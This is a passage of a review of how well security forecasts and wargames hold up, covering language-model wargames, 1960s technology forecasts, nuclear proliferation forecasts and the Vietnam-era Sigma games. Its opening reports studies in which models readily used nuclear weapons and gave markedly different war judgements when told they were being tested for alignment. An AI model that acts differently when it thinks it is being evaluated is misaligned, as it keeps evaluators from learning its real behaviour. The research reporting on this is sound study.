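Language models can be very aggressive players in wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models played a simulated 14-day crisis, and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and they readily used nuclear weapons, although full strategic attacks were rare.

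Payne's games contained no human players, so they don't show whether people would have behaved differently. Adding a deadline also changed the results. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to a third. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. The two studies therefore give very different pictures of how models handle a crisis.

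Small changes in wording can also change models' answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He asked ten times about each of 32 situations, which varied in the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Willingness fell for all 20 models, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3.

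The extra sentence, which had nothing to do with war, also changed which factor most influenced the models' answers. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it. A researcher using models to learn what leads governments to war would therefore get a different answer depending on whether the sentence was included.

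The language of the prompt can have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests models in Japanese as well as English. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some of those models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. The benchmark paper also cites a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

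Human players are sensitive to wording too, as the forecasters in Istanbul were when a scenario mentioned Poland. But human players bring different careers, temperaments and opinions to the same briefing, which reduces the effect of any one phrase, while every copy of a model starts from the same training.

### Using models to multiply runs

Chupilkin's experiment had 12,800 judgements, far more than a human wargame could collect, so the average for a given prompt is very precise. But adding one sentence to the prompt moved the average by more than 13 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). The uncertainty about which prompt to use is therefore much larger than the uncertainty that repetition removes.

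A forecast from human players already assumes that the game's results carry over to the real world. Using models adds the assumption that they act as human players would, and more runs do not make that assumption any more likely to hold. Adding different models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In the crisis simulations, the six models agreed with each other slightly more than with the students, which suggests that they share some tendencies.

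One defence is that models don't need to copy people to be useful. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses them to study how features of a conflict, such as the number of parties or whether they can communicate, affect cooperation and war. It does not claim that states would behave the same way. Such work can suggest hypotheses to test in experiments with people. Models can also try out a scenario before the experts arrive, to find confusing instructions or options nobody would choose, and they can propose moves the designers missed. An idea for a surprise attack is just as valuable if it comes from a model, as long as people then judge whether it would work.

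Model-only games are also direct evidence of how the models behave. A government that plans to use a model as an adviser in a crisis needs to know that the model never backs down in Payne's game, whether or not a human leader would.

Using models to forecast human decisions first requires a proper comparison with people. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models play a bargaining game over Greenland, and the researchers say the best next step would be to have people play it with the same roles and the same eight actions. Several human groups would have to play each role, so that the agreement between models and people could be compared with the agreement among people.

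Researchers could then use Green's method to test the models against real outcomes. They could take disputes that ended after a model's training, disguise them, have copies of the model play the parties, and count how often the copies reached the real decision. The disputes would have to be recent because a model may have read how older ones ended and could recognize them even with the names changed. Researchers would also need to word the prompts for each dispute in several ways, since a good score that depended on one wording would be of little use in the next crisis.

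## Long-range technology and threat forecasts checked against events

The experiments described so far used questions whose answers the researchers already knew or would learn fairly soon, but security workshops often look ten to thirty years ahead. The only direct way to test judgement that far ahead is to find old forecasts and check what happened, and few people have done this. Most of them scored forecasts of technology, because it is easier to find out whether a machine exists than to score a warning about an attack that never came.

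### Scoring the forecasts of the 1960s

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes RAND's best-known Delphi study. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 took part, including 35 RAND staff and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons, each answered four questionnaires. For most of the inventions listed, the experts estimated the date by which each had an even chance of existing. Gordon and Helmer combined the median dates into pictures of the world in 1984 and 2000.

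Some of the forecasts were right, such as worldwide communication by satellite. But those of a permanent Moon base and a crewed flight past Mars or Venus by 1984 were wrong, as were those of fusion power and people on Mars by 2000.

Gordon later wrote *The Delphi Method*, a guide for the Millennium Project, a futures research group. In it he names thirteen of the 1964 forecasts as on target and five as big misses. The thirteen include oral contraceptives, which American women had been able to get since 1960. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) also mentions them among the successes. Automatic translation is on the list too, although it was forecast to be improving communication worldwide by 1984, and machines that translate well came decades later. The Moon base is on neither list. Gordon calls his review cursory, and it shows how easily forecasters can build a favourable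 record by picking the examples and leaving out the dates. The futurist Andy Hines adds in *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) that anybody who makes enough predictions will get some right by chance.

The study's date ranges were also so wide that events were unlikely to fall far outside them. For an event that the panel expected in 2000, the middle half of the estimates ran from about 1988 to 2024 on average. Gordon and Helmer admit that many, perhaps most, of their questions were ambiguous, and that some asked for the date of a change that could only be gradual.

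Population forecasts are easier to score because they are numerical. The panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. If the 1963 population of 3.1 billion had kept growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, it would have reached 6.4 billion. Extending that trend would have missed by about 0.3 billion, while the experts missed by about 1 billion. They correctly predicted that growth would slow, but they expected it too soon.

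A better test is to score every forecast on a list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research institute, published 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight technologists and futurists independently rate all 100, and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The five-point scale ran from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" down to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast was counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction", the second-best grade (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

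The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The four worst-rated forecasts were two on human hibernation, one on nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and one on cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. The 1964 panel had also expected missile defences to be quite effective by 1984. Kahn had started his career at RAND, so the agreement between the two groups was weak evidence that they were right.

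Muehlhauser points out that we can't tell how good a 45% hit rate is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. Kahn and Wiener wrote that responsible opinion considered each innovation highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, that they meant only that most items had a good chance. But Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of "less likely" innovations and gave those probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have considered the first hundred more likely than that.

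### Why success rates range from 14% to 76%

Other studies of technology forecasts report very different success rates. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory found that 1990s forecasts about the technology of ground warfare in 2020 were 76% accurate on average. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, an Army study project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Only the Army project was much like a workshop, so the result is mainly evidence about individual authors.

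Ten senior Army scientists judged 81 statements from these sources. Each judge scored only the statements in fields they knew, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A statement counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or had put it into use, even experimentally. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the score, giving more weight to the judges who knew most about the field.

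*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a much stricter rule. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span from the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event happened between 2014 and 2026.

| Forecasts | Who scored them | What counted as success | Success rate |
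|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations by 2000, made in 1967 | Albright's eight judges | Average rating of at least "a good prediction" | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies by 2020, made in the 1990s | Ten Army scientists, for Kott and Perconti | Tested prototype, sale or experimental use in any developed country, with partial credit | 76% |
| Technology events up to 10 years ahead | Fye and colleagues | Event within 30% of the time span, early or late | 38–39% |
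| Technology events 11 or more years ahead | Fye and colleagues | The same | 14% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the studies' different scoring rules. If someone forecast in 1996 that a certain drone would exist by 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005, Kott and Perconti's judges would call the forecast entirely true, while Fye and colleagues would call it a failure. The looser rule is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to research. The stricter one is reasonable for an army, which could be badly unprepared if it expected a weapon in 2020 and met it in 2005.

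Accuracy scores also depend on whether forecasts receive partial credit. Hines graded Kahn and Wiener's list alone and strictly, and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Counting the close ones would have raised the score to 74%, almost exactly Kott and Perconti's figure, whereas Albright's judges had scored the same list at 45%.

Kott and Perconti also changed the forecasts before scoring them. They left out statements too vague to judge, which was sensible but means the 76% covers only the clearer ones. They also removed caveats, so "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". An author who had only called something possible could get full credit if it arrived and full blame if it didn't. The 81 statements also include near-opposites from different authors, one of which was likely to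 be right whatever happened. For example, one statement says that an aerial gunship will have an electromagnetic gun, and another says that no ground or air platform will have one.

The biggest problem is that nearly all the statements predict that something will exist, so their success rate is simply the proportion of the listed technologies that somebody built. A reader who expected every weapon described in a defence magazine to be built might have scored as well, just as John Finley's critic got 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. To show skill, forecasters must also name technologies that will fail to appear. Kott and Perconti describe a rare study that included such predictions, a 1981 Delphi on mental health care which predicted that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that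 well about one time in 21, so this is modest evidence of foresight on one subject.

Kott and Perconti also report a higher figure: 89% of forecasts pointed to an area with significant progress and active research funding. By that standard, the 1964 forecast of fusion power by 2000 was correct. The measure may help someone who manages a research budget, but it is of little use for predicting what technology an enemy will have.

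None of these studies counts the technologies that appeared but that no one on the list had forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this their most serious limitation, because a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face "a catastrophic surprise". Workshops on emerging risks exist largely to prevent such surprises, but a list of old predictions cannot show how many were missed.

### Which technology forecasts did better

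In several studies, forecasts about computing and information were the most accurate. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate for information technology and 65% accurate for weapons, vehicles and protection. The highest score was 95%, for sensors, and the lowest was 50%, for weapons fired at visible targets. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to forecast, though their data did not explain why.

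Albright suggests that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster only had to expect the trend to continue. Wording may also have helped the computing forecasts, because many different outcomes would count as "pervasive business use of computers", whereas a forecast of human hibernation for months is specific.

Forecasting methods that use trends seem to be more accurate than opinion alone. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time span made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. Expert methods had the highest proportion of predicted events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. In a follow-up study of 435 forecasts, Mullins found that every method did better than uninformed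 guessing and that trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the results hard to learn from, partly because many old forecasts were vague. For example, a 1975 forecast said that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, so the scorer has to decide whether a brief test would count.

It is unclear whether experts usually expect technologies to arrive earlier than they do. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi study and found that their forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Using a much wider sample, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

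In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) wants armies to forecast continuously from historical trends. He fitted a curve to weapons from the longbow to the tank, measuring the energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and weight. The measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and every 15 years afterwards. He argues that forecasting this way in the 1990s would have shown that the technology for the Army's failed Future Combat System was decades away. But he makes this claim in hindsight, and he already had seven centuries of data when he chose a measure that fits a smooth curve. Still, a workshop could ask its experts whether a weapon will be built and use trend data to estimate when.

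### Which countries would get the bomb

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation are partly about technology and partly about what governments will decide. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, some of which could not be checked until 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

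The forecasters worked alone and spent about a minute on each country. The researchers counted forecasters as specialists if they said the subject was a substantial part of their professional work and, in 1997, had also written about it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including the one about Russia's border with Ukraine.

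| Averaged over all three time spans | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, proliferation | 23% | 45% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, borders | 24% | 27% |

Specialists were clearly better at forecasting proliferation. They gave higher probabilities to the countries that got the bomb and lower ones to those that did not, so their advantage did not come from raising the alarm more often. Over 10 and 25 years they easily beat forecasts of no change and of the base rate, even though that base rate was calculated from what later happened. On borders, knowing the subject made no measurable difference.

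This is the best evidence that experts can see a security danger 25 years ahead, but it depends on three countries. The statistical tests compare 126 combinations of country and time span, as though Pakistan over 10 years and Pakistan over 25 years were separate pieces of evidence. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was quiet. They also checked how much the result depended on luck, and found that the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger if Iran had also acquired a bomb, and slightly smaller if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran.

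A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists know how to watch for. Borders can move because a state collapses or a leader decides to invade, and years of studying secession may not help much in predicting either. The forecasts of border change were too low on average, and their errors grew over time about two and a half times as fast as those of the proliferation forecasts.

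Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, most of all over 25 years. On borders, the generalists' average was slightly more accurate than the specialists'. Averaging does not require a meeting, so an organiser planning a workshop on a subject like borders would need some reason to think that discussion would add more than averaging does.

### Warnings about a single catastrophe

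Tetlock and colleagues could compare forecasts on dozens of countries, but most threat forecasts concern a single event, so their accuracy is much harder to judge. The 1964 RAND panel put the chance of another major war at 10% within ten years, and at 20% or 25% within twenty-five (Gordon and Helmer print both figures). These estimates are consistent with each other, since at a constant risk, a 10% chance of war within ten years implies a 23% chance within twenty-five (1 − 0.9^2.5). No such war occurred, but that was the most likely outcome whether the true risk was 2% or 40%.

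The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave average estimates of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next twenty-five, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Because nobody used one, the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. When a feared event doesn't happen, the lowest estimate always scores best, even if the forecaster was merely complacent.

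For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*p*) when an event they gave probability *p* happens. A forecaster who had said 5% would get a penalty of 3.0, and one who had said 0.1% would get 6.9. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.998. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a strong reason not to assign a disaster a near-zero probability.

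In December 2008 a US congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Early in 2010 it repeated the warning in stronger terms. *Biological Threats* (2010), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes it as saying that a biological attack that "will fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" was highly likely within four years. No such attack took place.

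"More likely than not" could mean 51%, so a single failure does not refute the forecast. The word "unless" also made the forecast conditional on governments not doing enough, although the commission was still calling for urgent action in 2010 and so presumably thought they had not. The term "weapon of mass destruction" is ambiguous too. In April 2013 American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one, because the term in federal law covers ordinary bombs. The commission did not mean such bombs, but someone could cite the charge to argue that its forecast was correct.

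Defenders of such warnings argue that a good one can look wrong because it prevents the event. Gordon and Helmer showed in 1964 that a forecaster can allow for this effect. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance of an attack after a panel announces that the chance is *x*. Suppose that the chance would be 30% with no announcement and that precautions reduce it by half the announced figure, so *f*(*x*) = 0.30 − 0.5*x*. If the panel announces 30%, the chance falls to 15% and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 20%, the chance falls to 20% and the forecast is right. A panel can therefore publish a figure that already includes the reaction to it, though it has to guess how strong the reaction will be.

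By contrast, a Delphi study on biological attack, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), asked for numerical estimates. Over two rounds, it surveyed 59 American experts in biology, public health, defence, intelligence-related fields and arms control. One question was how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. Boddie, Watson and colleagues explain that judging whether legitimate research might help an attacker first requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a presentation to a meeting of the states in the Biological Weapons Convention, Boddie (2015) reports that the experts still disagreed widely.

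Such disagreement limits a panel's accuracy whatever the true chance of the event. Suppose half of a panel says 10% and the other half says 80%. The two errors add up to at least 70 points, so the experts' average error is at least 35 points. A ministry that saw only the average forecast, 45%, would not know how sharply its advisers disagreed.

The ten-year forecast period ended in 2025 without any publicly known large-scale attack. Each expert's answer can now be scored, with a Brier score of 0.01 for a 10% forecast and 0.64 for an 80% one, but a single outcome is not enough to tell whether the experts who gave low probabilities understood the danger better. An attack that investigators mistook for a natural outbreak would also be missing from the record.

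The study's other findings are even harder to check. The experts thought that states were significantly less likely than terrorists and other groups to use biological weapons. That difference in their opinions was too large to attribute to chance, but this doesn't show that the opinions were right. They also estimated how likely intelligence agencies were to give usable warning of an attack. The chart of their answers runs from 5% to 75%, and nobody can check these estimates without an attack. Of the 59 experts, 51 agreed that some research crosses a "red line", but few of them said where the line was.

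Newer studies ask more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The year and death threshold are clear, but whether people caused an epidemic could still be disputed, as it has been for Covid-19.

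### From building a weapon to using it

A forecast that a technology will exist can come true in many ways. If twenty companies and governments each have an independent 10% chance of building it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and a panel can expect the technology without knowing which of them will build it. Threat forecasts usually have to be more specific, because a government preparing for an attack needs to know who would carry it out, against whom and by what means. Each of those details depends on decisions that a few people may not have made yet.

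The Bulletin article argues that tabletop exercises on bioterrorism often went straight from what is possible to what someone will do, using unrealistic figures for how diseases behave and ignoring how hard it is for a terrorist group to organise an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. The anthrax in the 2001 letters, which many people took as confirmation of the catastrophic scenarios, apparently came from an American biodefence laboratory with far better facilities than any terrorist had. The Graham–Talent commission itself accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were still rudimentary. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists in general were much better at judging what would be feasible than at foreseeing its long-term social consequences.

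The evidence for this difference is uneven. Researchers have scored hundreds of technology forecasts, often generously, while the best-known warnings of attack supply one outcome each. The most direct comparison would score both kinds of forecast from the same forecasters, and the material for it exists. Kott and Perconti's five sources also predicted how armies would fight in 2020. Kott and Perconti thought many of these predictions "exceptionally prescient" but left them out of their assessment, along with everything on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Researchers could extract all of them, including the ones that now look foolish, and give them to judges who do not know who wrote each one.

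## Cold War political-military games compared with what followed

Wargames are harder to score than old lists of technology forecasts, which researchers can check one item at a time. The record of a game shows what a few teams did in an imagined crisis, usually with no estimate of how likely it was. Many Cold War games also concerned a nuclear war that never happened, which makes them as hard to check as a warning of a single catastrophe. But American officials did game the Vietnam War shortly before the United States fought it.

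### Two RAND games with opposite endings

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND each built a game about US-Soviet rivalry, and both named theirs the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the two games, explains that the mathematicians wanted a model precise enough to predict where a strategy would lead. Olaf Helmer, a co-inventor of the Delphi method, helped design their game. He wanted all expert judgement to go into the rules, so that players would respond to events much as a computer responds to its inputs.

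The mathematicians' players jointly ran 19 countries with simple economies of five commodities, and could see most of what was on each other's boards. A table set the damage from hydrogen bombs in advance. In one category of attack, the target lost half its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its armed forces. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of an invented Middle East then occupied both. Another run ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

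RAND's social scientists thought this model was ridiculous and made their own, which relied on the players' knowledge of each country's politics and history. No player in it used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called in print for bold policies became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

The history attributes the difference to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their players, their rules and how much each side could see, and nobody swapped the players to see which difference mattered. *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel, 1977) describes something closer to that test, run twenty years later. Yale students replayed a CIA game about islands disputed by China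 and Vietnam, with results similar to the professionals'. If that holds generally, the nuclear wars in the mathematicians' games probably resulted more from the rules than from the players' personalities. Either way, a sponsor who had paid for only one of the RAND games would have had no hint that the other was producing the opposite result.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran ten games on Southeast Asia under the code name Sigma. The players in 1964 included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force; and John McCone, the director of the CIA. *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion with historians of the Vietnam War, describes the games as seminar games with written moves. A control team of experts judged what the moves would achieve and wrote the next situation.

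The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* documents a game held on 6–9 April 1964. It had two moves and three teams of about 15 people. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the third played China. Control, the group running the game, had no fixed rules for deciding what happened.

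*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes from several of the final reports. The American side used nearly the same strategy from game to game. It bombed North Vietnam in the hope of breaking the government's will, but the bombing did not work.

| Game | Subject and players | Course or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Laos, with the crisis spreading to Vietnam | American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time" |
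| April 1964 | Whether to escalate; senior officials | A war of several years, with more than 500,000 American troops |
| September 1964 | Whether bombing would make North Vietnam give up; senior officials | Bombing failed to stop the war in the South |
| July 1965 | Escalation again; middle-ranking officers and officials | Similar to 1964, with bombing drawing China in |
| September 1966 | How to reach negotiations; senior officials | The American team and control disagreed about whether bombing would bring a truce |

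The organisers had scheduled another game for 31 October 1963, but archivists have not found its records. The 1966 and 1967 games were both about getting to negotiations.

### Hits and misses

The main warnings were right. North Vietnam did not give in to gradually increasing bombing, the war lasted years, and the number of American troops reached about 540,000 in 1969. Large protests followed in the United States. The organisers had written in the report on the April 1964 game that the policy would need strong backing from Congress and the public.

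Presenters at the Hoover Institution event also praised the games' accuracy on dates. In one game, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the control team chose how far to move the calendar each time it wrote a new scene, and other scenes were far off. In the April 1964 game, Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, flew to New York in July 1964, addressed the United Nations in fluent English and showed photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. He never made such a trip, and the scene implies that American bombing was well under way by that summer, when the sustained campaign against the North did not begin until 2 March 1965. A scene from the second 1964 game has air strikes on 2 April 1965, a month late. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but never joined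 the ground fighting as it had in Korea.

The broad warnings deserve more credit than the dates, and Schneider and Ganz are impressed that they stayed the same despite changes of scenario, rules and players. But the ten games were not independent evidence, because the same Pentagon organisation ran them and some officials played more than once. William Sullivan, who played on the communist side in April 1964, had helped to prompt a RAND study of what motivated the Viet Cong. John McNaughton, who seems to have played on that side in both 1964 games, heard its findings. RAND's researchers had interviewed about 145 prisoners and defectors and concluded that the insurgents were highly motivated. If the Sigma games' results had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, ten games would provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Schneider herself says the organisers "hunched in the correct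 direction", and that a hundred more runs might have ended very differently.

The games also tested a narrow range of policies. The historian Mark Moyar objects that they mostly examined gradual pressure, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a heavy blow at the start. He notes that North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after the much heavier bombing of 1972. That is weak evidence that a heavy blow would have worked in 1965, since by 1972 the United States had withdrawn most of its troops, and the agreement let North Vietnamese forces stay in the South. But Moyar is right that a game can't show the results of a policy nobody played.

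Most of the games were also based on the assumption that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow, which was the main reason for fighting the war. Communists took Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not fall. Moyar thinks American intervention helped save them, but others disagree. The Sigma games provide little evidence on this question because the control team built the assumption into the scenarios.

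### What playing added

American officials had doubts about bombing before the September 1964 game. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a secret study led by Robert Johnson of the State Department. Walt Rostow, the department's head of policy planning, had ordered it to test the idea that bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgents. Johnson's committee doubted the idea from the start and warned that escalation could cause political trouble at home, and that the South Vietnamese and Laotian governments might collapse during it.

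The study included a wargame, presumably the September Sigma game, in which General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team. Instead of giving in, Wheeler's team sent more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing while the situation in the South became "worse than ever". This result supported an opinion the committee already held, and an official who wanted only the forecast could have gotten it from the paper study.

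A game can still add evidence to an analyst's doubts. Wheeler's refusal to yield is the kind of evidence that outperformed unaided judgement in Green's role-play experiments. It is harder to judge how well his refusal reflects what North Vietnam would do. The country's real leaders had spent their lives fighting to reunify it, so they had more reason to hold out than he did. But Wheeler faced no bombing and lost nothing by holding out in a game.

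McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, both recorded that playing the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why they were considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had shown that the attacks would not work.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Other players blamed the design. LeMay complained that control had given too little weight to air power, and Bundy thought the results too pessimistic. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Schneider says that many officials did not believe control's guesses and that its judgements about American public opinion angered some players.

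Critics of the games had a valid objection to the method. The control team decided what bombing achieved, so the finding that bombing fails was partly the team's own opinion, and nobody in 1964 could tell whether that opinion was a good one. But McNamara's approach also required a guess. Analysts could use a calculation of how many factories a raid would destroy to forecast surrender only if they assumed how the enemy would feel about losing them.

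The 1965 game was also badly timed. Johnson's decisive meetings on sending troops took place on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the decision on 28 July. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates the game to 26–30 July. Senior officials cut their planned briefing from a few hours to 30 minutes, and the game's director complained about it for three paragraphs in the report. Schneider thinks games matter most before people have made up their minds. She contrasts Sigma with earlier games on Berlin that Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David, which officials remembered in the real crises that followed.

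Schneider favours a more cynical explanation. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a State Department official, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. On this view, the administration staged the games partly to keep the Joint Chiefs busy, and the games could do that even if nobody cared about the results.

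It is also possible that officials believed the warning and went ahead anyway. Moyar reads the records as showing that President Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought that leaving would be worse. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest any strategy that would have prevented an eventual communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a settlement that led to one quickly. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the Sigma results got past McNamara to the president. Kempster, relying on Robert Johnson, thinks the president probably read the committee's study. If so, the president saw much the same forecast without the game.

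### Violence in games and in real crises

RAND researchers compared escalation in their own games with the history of real crises. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about imagined European crises in the late 1960s, one in northern Europe, one over Berlin and one in the south. In each, the Soviet side used force or pressure against an area where the United States was locally weaker. The games had between five and a dozen players, who met for part of each day over two days to two weeks.

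All three crises escalated, and Averch and Lavin attribute much of this to the games' design. The two sides could communicate only through formal notes and hot-line messages, which the control team screened. They had no ambassadors for quiet talks and no go-betweens whose words a government could disown. Each side tended to see a diplomatic note as weakness unless a military move backed it, and a team that waited often lost its better options. The American players began with small steps. When the Soviet team matched each one, the Americans concluded that small steps were useless and made a large jump. Averch and Lavin thought this often led to too little pressure at low levels of violence and too much at high ones.

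Some of the games' organisers thought a real crisis might well have escalated more slowly. They left open whether it would have stopped at a lower level, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe. They were more confident that the Soviet players retaliated in kind more often than the real Soviet Union did. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, retaliation in kind might have meant putting pressure on West Berlin, which the Soviets did not do. The organisers also knew of no crisis in which the Soviets had persisted as much as the Soviet teams did in the games. This comparison rests on their reading of a few crises rather than a count, but they were criticising their own work.

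In the southern game, control prolonged the crisis. It had told the Soviet team that a third country's loyalty was wavering, and the team responded by offering to accept the American terms. Control then changed the third country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. This is reasonable when a dozen busy people have set aside two weeks to study a crisis. But a count of how many of these games escalated would partly reflect the organisers' need to keep the exercise going.

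Averch and Lavin concluded that crisis games have "poor predictive qualities". They valued the games for raising questions and for exposing military needs that a fixed list of targets and weapons would not reveal, such as being able to move supplies and units quickly to a threatened area.

### Do players use nuclear weapons too readily?

The historical record can rule out the opening exchange of hydrogen bombs by RAND's mathematicians as typical behaviour, but it can't show whether a game in which one run in five ends in nuclear use is too violent. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the games began in the middle of severe crises, and there have been few of those in the real world. If there have been ten comparable crises and none ended in nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use in such crises could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten runs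 of a game.

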